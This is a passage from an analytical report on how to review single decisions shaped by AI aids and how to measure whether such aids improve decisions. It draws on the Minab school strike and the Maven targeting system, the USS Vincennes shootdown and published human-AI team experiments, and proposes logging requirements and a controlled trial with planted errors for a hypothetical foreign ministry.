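Σ C(20, *k*) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3²⁰⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 0 to 9, which is about 0.017.

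C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 20 decisions succeed. Bad luck alone would produce a result this poor only about 1.7 per cent of the time, so the ministry would have good reason to suspect something was wrong.

The total does not show what went wrong. The staff may have been overconfident, or they may have estimated the odds well while other departments carried out the decisions badly. The 20 decisions may also be less independent than they look. If 12 of them concerned Dostan and its government changed halfway through, that one event could have caused many of the failures.

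The ministry also has to choose its test in advance. If it examined ten equally accurate teams with 20 decisions each, there would be about a 16 per cent chance that at least one had nine or fewer successes by luck alone. Passing the test is also weak evidence of accuracy, because a team whose true success rate was only 50 per cent would still get ten or more successes 59 per cent of the time.

### Claims about what would have happened

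Suppose the dispute later turned into a war, and an opposition leader said that returning the sergeant would have avoided it. Nobody could test this claim by replaying that October with the other choice. Fischhoff similarly points out that no later event can disprove an estimate that the chance of nuclear war in the 1960s was 7 per cent, or 98.6 per cent. Only an estimate of 100 per cent can be ruled out, because no such war happened.

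Some counterfactual claims still deserve more belief than others, and the best support for them comes from the other side's records. If Dostan's archives open and the cabinet minutes show that ministers had agreed on the morning after the shooting to accept an inquiry in exchange for the sergeant, the opposition leader has a real case. An AI can help by searching and translating those archives, and historians can check the passages it finds. Interviews with former ministers are weaker evidence, because the ministers also know how events turned out and may want to look reasonable.

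Comparable disputes can help if reviewers ask why each government chose as it did, since countries may return prisoners mainly in disputes that are already cooling. A forecast made before the decision also helps. If the staff wrote that evening that returning the sergeant had an 80 per cent chance of producing an inquiry, critics can at least show that the option looked promising at the time.

A simulated crisis is much weaker evidence, because a peaceful ending reflects the model's assumptions about Dostan. Information that the real choice ended in war may also bias the model towards the alternative.

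A claim about a long chain of events is harder to support than one about a short chain, because every step has to happen. For the sergeant's return to have prevented the war, Dostan would have had to accept the inquiry, the brigade would have had to go home, and no later incident could have restarted the dispute. If each step had an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. The review team can be much more confident that two days' notice would have let most of the workers get home, because it can check this shorter claim against bus timetables and border records.

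## Reviewing a decision that an AI aid helped to shape

Marenia's reviewers have a full record of one evening, which is much more than people reviewing a real decision usually have. Those people also need to work out how much of a bad result came from the data, the aid, its users or their institution. The US strike on the school in Minab, in southern Iran, is the case with the most public evidence, and even there the official findings are still secret.

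### The strike and the unpublished inquiry

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school shortly after 11 a.m. Teachers were sending pupils home because the war had started, and many parents had half an hour's notice or less. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, lists at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Both boys and girls died, although many reports call the school a girls' school.

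According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission reached the same totals and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) put the toll at 175 or more in March. In April, Minab's prosecutor lowered the official toll from 168 to 156, a figure that includes a fetus. The figure of 168 is ambiguous because some reports use it for all the dead, while others use it for the children alone and count 14 adults separately. The lists of names are better evidence because researchers can check each name against other accounts.

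By 11 March a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, according to officials quoted in The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026). By June the military had said publicly only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a base of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces. The Pentagon gave the full inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, which ran the campaign. According to Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command had held it since. President Trump said that month that he doubted there could be a conclusive report. In October Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that officials meant to delay publication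 until after the midterm elections. The Pentagon had announced no release date by 23 October and does not appear to have published the findings since.

Part of the usual review was also missing. After a notable strike, the military normally carries out a battle damage assessment in three stages. The first two establish whether the strike hit and damaged its target, and staff finished them within a week. In the third, analysts go through all the relevant imagery and intelligence to work out what happened. Cohen's sources said that leaders had not ordered this stage by early July. One of them thought the leaders feared embarrassment, because a third-stage assessment in 2025 had contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. A US official said the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage. Central Command let only a handful of officers see the inquiry's interviews,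 so most of those still planning strikes could not learn from them.

### From an old database entry to an approved target

Satellite images provide the firmest evidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites an analysis showing that the school gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that a play area was visible on Google Earth from 2017. Much of the other evidence comes from a Los Angeles Times report, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, and a Bloomberg investigation, summarised by EconoTimes.

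| Link | What happened | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The site changed | The school gained entrances separate from the Revolutionary Guard compound | Documented by satellite images |
| The database did not | Military records still listed the school as a Guard facility | Reported from unnamed officials by several outlets |
| A note went unread | In 2019 an analyst recorded the change in a tool with no link to the target database | Reported by the Los Angeles Times as a finding of the inquiry; no document is public |
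| Commanders bypassed warnings | Alerts marked the intelligence on possible targets as badly out of date | Reported from unnamed officials by CNN |
| Specialists were absent | Nobody from the civilian-harm staff assessed the site | The staff cuts are public; their effect on this strike rests on unnamed officials |
| Maven recommended the site | The military's targeting aid listed it for the first day of attacks | Disputed |
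| A person approved the strike | An officer accepted the target | Widely accepted, but no public record shows who it was or what they saw |

The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering updates by hand. Its automated replacement is years late, and the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the system's shortcomings in 2020. The general weakness was therefore well known before the war. It is less clear why this entry went uncorrected, since staff reviewed the building several times.

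If CNN's sources are right about the warnings, commanders knew that some of their intelligence was old. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the alerts were part of the platform staff use to develop targets. The sources said that commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. US doctrine also includes target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is not publicly known whether Central Command skipped it.

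### Competing explanations

In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gave the first detailed explanation. It cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who thought the compound had probably been on a target list the military had built up over decades. They also thought human reviewers would have looked at the compound again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search or a closer comparison of satellite images could have revealed the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

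A month later, Crootof argued in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) that the process for choosing targets mattered more than whether AI was part of it. The Pentagon had hired about 166 people under a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm, then eliminated their posts. Crootof, a law professor, cites no inside account of the strike, so she explains why such a mistake had become more likely but not how this one happened. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also criticised the institution, saying that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs.

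In September, a Bloomberg investigation reported a larger role for AI. People involved in the internal review said that Maven had recommended the site and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much, which would be automation bias. Maven had also cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes. In October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision. Both accounts could be true, because an officer can approve a recommendation without examining it.

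Albergotti and Bloomberg could both be partly right. An AI system that searched the web might have found the school, while Maven repeated an error in the military's records, as Kevin Baker had argued. Later reporting weakens Albergotti's claim that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target, because CNN's sources described explicit warnings.

Reviewers should not try to divide the blame into shares that add up to 100 per cent, because the strike depended on several failures. If someone had copied the analyst's unread 2019 note into the database, the school would probably have come off the target list. If commanders had acted on the alerts, they might have discovered what was in the note. Either step could have prevented the strike, so neither the failure to update the database nor the commanders' haste excuses the other.

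Maven's contribution is harder to establish. If the compound had been on a list for decades, planners might have chosen it without any recommendation. But Maven's speed may still have mattered. If planners had needed hours to produce each list, they might have attacked fewer sites on the first day and had time to check this one. Reviewers who considered only whether Maven's recommendation was wrong would miss that effect.

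### Central Command's response

Central Command responded partly by adding more AI. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a civilian use. The military also uses more public information and has strengthened its procedures for reviewing targets before a strike.

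Adding the public information is probably the most useful change, because it gives analysts evidence from outside the faulty database. But Maven still cannot correct that database, so an error remains there for every other user until a person fixes it. The Yeshiva World mentions neither new links to the other intelligence tools nor a larger civilian-harm staff.

Extra flags also do little to stop commanders from bypassing them. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 planned targets have become civilian sites, and that the new checks flag 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. Staff would receive 18 correct flags and 98 false ones, so only about one flag in six would be right. Staff in a hurry might start dismissing every flag. The two civilian sites that the checks missed could also get less scrutiny than before, because they would appear to have passed. A stricter rule would keep each flagged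 target off the strike list until a named person had opened a current image and recorded why the target was still valid. Nobody has published a test of the new checks, so it is unknown whether they would have caught the school.

### Errors despite correct data

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing along a commercial route. But crew members reported that it was descending and took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter.

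Crootof, by contrast, writes that Aegis gave the airliner a fighter's symbol and that the crew deferred to it despite contradictory data. She treats the case as an example of automation bias. The two accounts are compatible because a display can show a wrong label alongside a correct altitude. Investigators could compare the altitude with the crew's reports because the ship had recorded its data. Without the recording, they would have had to rely much more on the crew's memory of a diving fighter.

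Both disasters could be described as human error, but they require nearly opposite training. The staff who approved the Minab strike apparently trusted a record they should have checked, while the Vincennes crew acted against correct measurements that their system could have shown them.

An aid can also be accurate and still contribute to a wrongful death. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) draws on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* to describe a US raid in Syria in 2019. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat. He said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. Maven's detection was accurate, and the attack would probably not have happened without it. If Barakat was telling the truth, the mistake was to treat the vehicle as hostile.

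### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's November 2026 Airwars investigation also examines US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports the counts needed to calculate deaths per strike.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
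| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a rise in deaths per strike. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is weaker evidence, because chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in four.

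Maven could have led to more strikes, because finding more targets is one of its purposes. But the rules for strikes also changed. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", according to The Intercept (2020). This removed a requirement for near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The looser rules covered about nine months of the earlier two-year period and all of the later one. The administration also allowed officers lower in the chain of command to approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Each of these changes could have increased deaths with or without Maven.

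The system's accuracy in Somalia is unknown as well. Manson reports that early Maven models correctly detected less than 30 per cent of objects in unfamiliar terrain, but their developers had first trained them on drone footage from Somalia, so they may have done better there.

Maven may still have contributed to the rise in deaths, or it may have limited it. To separate its effect from other causes, researchers would have to compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that didn't, all conducted under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, is well supported.

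### Four questions and the logs they need

Reviewers cannot assess an AI aid's influence on a decision if nobody recorded using it, and even the military may not know when it has used AI. In February 2024 a US strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. There were more than 85 targets that night, and Central Command's chief technology officer had said that AI helped identify them. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a spokesperson first said there was "no indication" that AI had played any part in al-Rawi's death, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether AI was used in the strike that killed him.

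| Question | Logs needed to answer it |
|---|---|
| What did the aid show? | A copy of each screen or answer, with the software version, the ranking, the date of every source and any warnings |
| What did it leave out? | The databases it could search, the results it found but did not display, and other relevant records as they stood that day |
| What could the person check in the time available? | When the recommendation arrived, what the person had permission to see, which documents they opened, how many other decisions were waiting, and their reason for overriding any warning |
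| Would the result have been different without the aid? | The options or targets on the list before the aid's recommendation, people's own earlier judgements, and a preserved copy of the system and its data |

In the Minab case, copies of the screens would show whether the alerts reached the officer who approved the strike or only the analysts who prepared the list. If only the analysts received them, the approving officer may have had no sign that anything was wrong. A search of the other intelligence tools would find the 2019 note, and a map of how the tools were connected would show that Maven could not have used it.

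The time reviewers had for each target helps show whether a person or the institution was careless. Maven reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Suppose 20 reviewers each worked two 12-hour shifts in the 48 hours before the attack. They would have had about 29 minutes per target, enough for an internet search and a comparison of two satellite images. A reviewer who did neither would need to explain why. Two reviewers working the same shifts would have had less than three minutes per target, and the blame would fall mainly on whoever had given them that much work.

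To answer the last question, reviewers need the target list from before Maven ranked anything. If planners had already put the compound near the top, the recommendation probably changed little. If it was near the bottom, reviewers would have to find out who or what moved it up. They could also rerun the preserved system with the school labelled correctly. If Maven then dropped the site, the old entry would be the likely cause of the recommendation. The rerun could not show whether commanders would have attacked anyway.

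Marenia's reviewers can ask the same questions about the border closure. Suppose the aid's briefing did not mention the Dostani workers, although the embassy had sent its warning cable three hours before the prime minister decided. If the cable had not yet reached the document store, whoever runs the store is at fault. If it was there but the aid ranked it fortieth and used only the top twenty passages, the aid contributed. If the briefing cited the cable and the prime minister's staff had two hours to open it, they share the responsibility. And if her own notes from that morning show that she knew about the workers and had already chosen the closure, the omission probably made no difference.

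## Measuring whether an aid improves decisions

A review of one decision, such as Marenia's border closure, can establish what an aid contributed to it, but not whether the aid improves the ministry's decisions in general. The ministry needs an experiment to measure that, comparing people alone, the AI alone, and people using the AI on the same task.

Suppose the task is to answer 100 yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as whether a cable supports a claim in a briefing. Officials alone get 70 per cent right, the aid alone gets 80, and officials using the aid get 77. Officials using the aid therefore score 7 points higher than officials alone, but 3 points lower than the better of the two, the aid alone. They might have overruled the aid on 13 questions, correcting a mistake in five cases and changing a right answer to a wrong one in eight.

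If the ministry insists that a person decides, the 7-point gain is the reason to offer the aid. The 3-point loss shows that officials choose poorly when to overrule the aid, and that a different way of working might help. For a narrow task such as flagging ambiguous clauses, the loss might also be a reason to let the aid work alone while officials check a sample. A study can detect the loss only if it also tests the AI alone.

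### What experiments have found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, most of which used AI that predates today's chatbots. To combine tests of accuracy, speed and quality, they divided each difference in average performance by the standard deviation of the scores. On average, people using AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

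The losses came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). Creation tasks, such as writing, showed a gain of 0.19, although with only 34 results the true figure could be zero. By this division, drafting Marenia's four options is a creation task and choosing among them is a decision task.

The relative skill of people and the AI mattered more. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on two tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. On identifying birds, they scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. This is probably because people who are good at a task can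 also tell when the AI is wrong.

Newer models haven't changed the overall pattern. A successor study, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), used AI agents to find experiments with generative AI and extract their results.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Results pooled | 370, from 106 experiments | 1,955, from 451 experiments |
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
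| People with AI, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The −0.35 comes from only 54 of the 451 experiments, the ones that tested the AI alone. Leaving out eight outliers shrinks it to −0.20. Experiments that gave people and AI separate parts of a task had better results on both measures, which supports dividing the work. But this is a correlation, and Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for the many comparisons they made. They also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the agents' work.

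A medical trial shows how much accuracy can be lost when people use a model to reach an answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,298 people in Britain were given descriptions of an illness and asked what might be wrong. Three language models, given the full description, named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5 per cent of the time, which was worse than a control group that mostly searched the web or relied on what they knew. A relevant condition appeared in about two-thirds to three-quarters of the transcripts. Some users had left out symptoms the model needed, and others had received a right answer but not used it. An official who asks about crossing a river at a ford without mentioning that the river is in flood could likewise get a less accurate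 answer.

The models in that trial are now old and the participants were not doctors, but doctors have had similar trouble. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. The paper also lists two earlier trials with broadly similar results.

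For forecasting, Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, ran a small pilot with questions on economics, business and international relations. The 35 people without AI had an average Brier score of 0.147, and the four models alone averaged 0.055 (lower is better). The 42 people with AI fell into three groups:

- 24 mostly adopted the model's answer and scored 0.104.
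- Nine used it to confirm a guess they had already made and scored 0.317, worse than answering 50 per cent every time.
- Nine argued back and forth with it and scored 0.038, better than any of the models.

The 42 averaged about 0.136 overall, hardly better than people without AI. Ming grouped them afterwards by how they had worked, so the pilot doesn't show that training officials to argue with a model would make them perform as well as the best nine.

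Some combinations of people and AI do outperform either alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with a language model's advice outperformed the better of the two working alone by about 10 per cent. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that pooling separate human and AI diagnoses gave the most accurate results, because people and machines make different mistakes. Pooling requires no discussion between the person and the AI, so discussion can't lead anyone to abandon a correct answer.

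People may also need practice with feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. Where the AI explained its advice, the human–AI combination scored 0.31 below the better of the two alone if participants got no such feedback and 0.30 above if they did, although the second figure is uncertain. No experiment assigned feedback at random. Marenia's officials would rarely get feedback, since they may wait years to learn what Dostan intended, if they ever do.

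### The shortage of foreign-policy evidence

Pozniak and Sania found twelve relevant papers among 79,954, or 0.015 per cent. Seven of the twelve concern games such as Diplomacy and Civilization. Of the five on real-world statecraft, two are the early wargame experiments by Rivera and Lamparth and their colleagues, one tests models' bias in territorial disputes, and one studies how models weigh interests against ethics. The fifth, *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), is a framework for commanders, not an experiment. None of the five appears to compare the same kind of staff with and without an aid.

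The count of twelve is probably too low. It covers public work up to April 2026, and Pozniak and Sania screened titles and abstracts, not full papers. They left out Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment and the 2025 foreign-policy benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, although they cite both. They checked 500 of the papers they rejected and found none that they should have included. If that sample was random, an error rate of 0.6 per cent would still be plausible, which is about 470 of the 78,600 rejected papers. Any classified trials would add to the total, but a ministry without access to them can't use them to choose an aid.

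The gap predates language models. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that, apart from physics-based models, few military models of battles or campaigns have ever been adequately validated, and that commanders receive inadequately validated models anyway.

The trial closest to diplomacy so far is *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (Ma, Jazmati and colleagues, 2026). In it, 800 members of the public had 15 minutes and 15 documents to prepare for a negotiation over food aid to a refugee camp, with or without AI. Two experienced negotiators had listed the points a good preparation should cover. An AI grader scored the preparations against that list, and the researchers had checked the grader against the negotiators' own marks. People with AI covered 3.65 percentage points more of the list. They were no better at spotting the risks in the deal they proposed, and they seldom asked the AI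 to check or challenge anything.

That is a small gain on a task much like Marenia's, and the gap on risks is worrying because a missed risk stranded the Dostani workers. More than half of the people who started the study are missing from the results, and drop-out differed between the groups, so even the small gain is uncertain. The study also had no AI-alone condition.

### What a ministry can measure

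| Outcome | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Clock time from the request to a plan that graders accept | Staff save an hour by leaving the checking to someone else |
| Errors caught | Share of deliberately planted errors that staff correct | Suspicious staff also delete claims that are true |
| Options considered | Number of different approaches, and share of an expert list covered | Five versions of one idea count as five options |
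| Calibration | Stated probabilities against results, over many forecasts | Easy questions flatter everyone |
| Consistency | How often teams with the same file reach the same judgement | Teams agree because one aid gave them all the same mistake |

The work needs to be timed because people judge speed badly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes research in which participants and experts all predicted that AI would save a lot of time, but it made the work slower.

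An accurately measured time saving is not evidence of better decisions. In the Air Force's DASH experiments, for example, the graders judged only whether the software's quick plans were workable. If Marenia's staff finishes its options at two in the afternoon instead of six, the decision improves only if somebody uses the four hours, perhaps to call the embassy about the workers. Speed is valuable in itself when an option is about to expire. Otherwise, the fairer test is to give both groups the same deadline and compare the quality of their work.

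Whether the policy succeeded would be the most interesting outcome to measure, but it is nearly useless for a trial. Even if ministers agreed on what counts as success, the trial would need too many decisions. If an aid raised the share of decisions that turn out well from 50 to 55 per cent, a considerable improvement, the ministry would have to follow about 1,560 decisions with the aid and as many without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Pozniak and Sania therefore recommend checking the steps that led to a decision, for example whether the evidence supports the assessment.

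### A trial for Marenia

The ministry could form teams of three officials and give each team one exercise case a month for six months. It should invent the cases or take them from disputes too recent to be in the model's training data. Officials would draw lots for who gets the aid, because if they could volunteer, the keenest users would all end up in one group. The ministry would also run the same files through the aid many times with no officials involved. These runs would slightly overstate the aid's performance, since somebody has already compiled a complete file for it.

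Retired diplomats then grade the plans without knowing who produced them. They agree on the criteria beforehand. Every plan uses the same template, because fluent AI prose can impress a grader or reveal which plans had AI help. Each grader also guesses which plans had AI help, and if most of the guesses are right, the grading was not blind.

A small ministry will struggle to find enough teams. With one case per team, a trial would need nearly 60 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 0.53, the average in the 2026 analysis. Giving each team several cases reduces that number, and allied ministries could share a trial.

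In a few extra cases, the organisers plant errors in the aid's output, such as a three-year-old equipment report with this week's date or a summary that omits the August exercise notice. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" part of responsible use, and planted errors are a direct way to evaluate it. The West Point cadets' experiment used a similar method, with wrong advice in about half the rounds. Marenia should use far fewer errors, since officials who see them often will become unusually alert. The organisers exclude these cases from the main comparison, because including them would make the aid look worse than it is, and they reveal every error afterwards.

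### Detecting lost skill

Officials who use an aid for months may check it less, or get worse at working without it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with such changes in behaviour. They propose starting and withdrawing the aid at different times for different people. In a simple version for Marenia, four groups of teams might score as follows in the sixth month (the figures are invented).

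| Teams' access to the aid | Score in month six |
|---|---|
| Never | 70 |
| Throughout | 77 |
| For the first time in month six | 79 |
| For five months, then withdrawn | 64 |

The aid adds 9 points at first use (79 − 70), and habit then reduces that gain by 2 (77 − 79), leaving the 7-point gain that an ordinary trial would measure. In the last row, teams that lose the aid score 6 points below teams that never had it, so a cyberattack that took the aid offline would leave the ministry worse off than if it had never bought the aid. Part of the drop might be due to disruption. A second month without the aid would help to show this, because disruption should fade quickly.

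Giving every team the aid on a random selection of cases would be cheaper, but Wang and Baiocchi show that this gives biased results if using the aid changes how people work afterwards. The cases without the aid then no longer show how people work when they have never had it. They also describe the evidence on whether AI erodes people's skills as "nascent", so Marenia can't look up the size of the effect instead of testing for it.

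### Retesting after updates

The trial has to use one fixed version of the model. When the ministry repeats its tests for leanings after an update, it should also rerun the AI-alone condition on a secret set of cases, including some new ones in case the old ones have leaked into the model's training data. The rerun takes an evening, and officials don't need to take part.

A better score for the AI alone does not guarantee better results from the officials who use it. Bean and colleagues found that neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how badly real people would do with the models. An updated aid might also make fewer mistakes but make them where officials haven't learned to check. Each update therefore also needs a short test with people, including planted errors, before officials use the new version for anything serious.

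Some aids change without an update. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an agent that keeps a memory of past work changes from one week to the next. They recommend setting conditions under which test results expire and naming someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Marenia could let its test results expire after six months, or sooner if the aid gains access to a new database.
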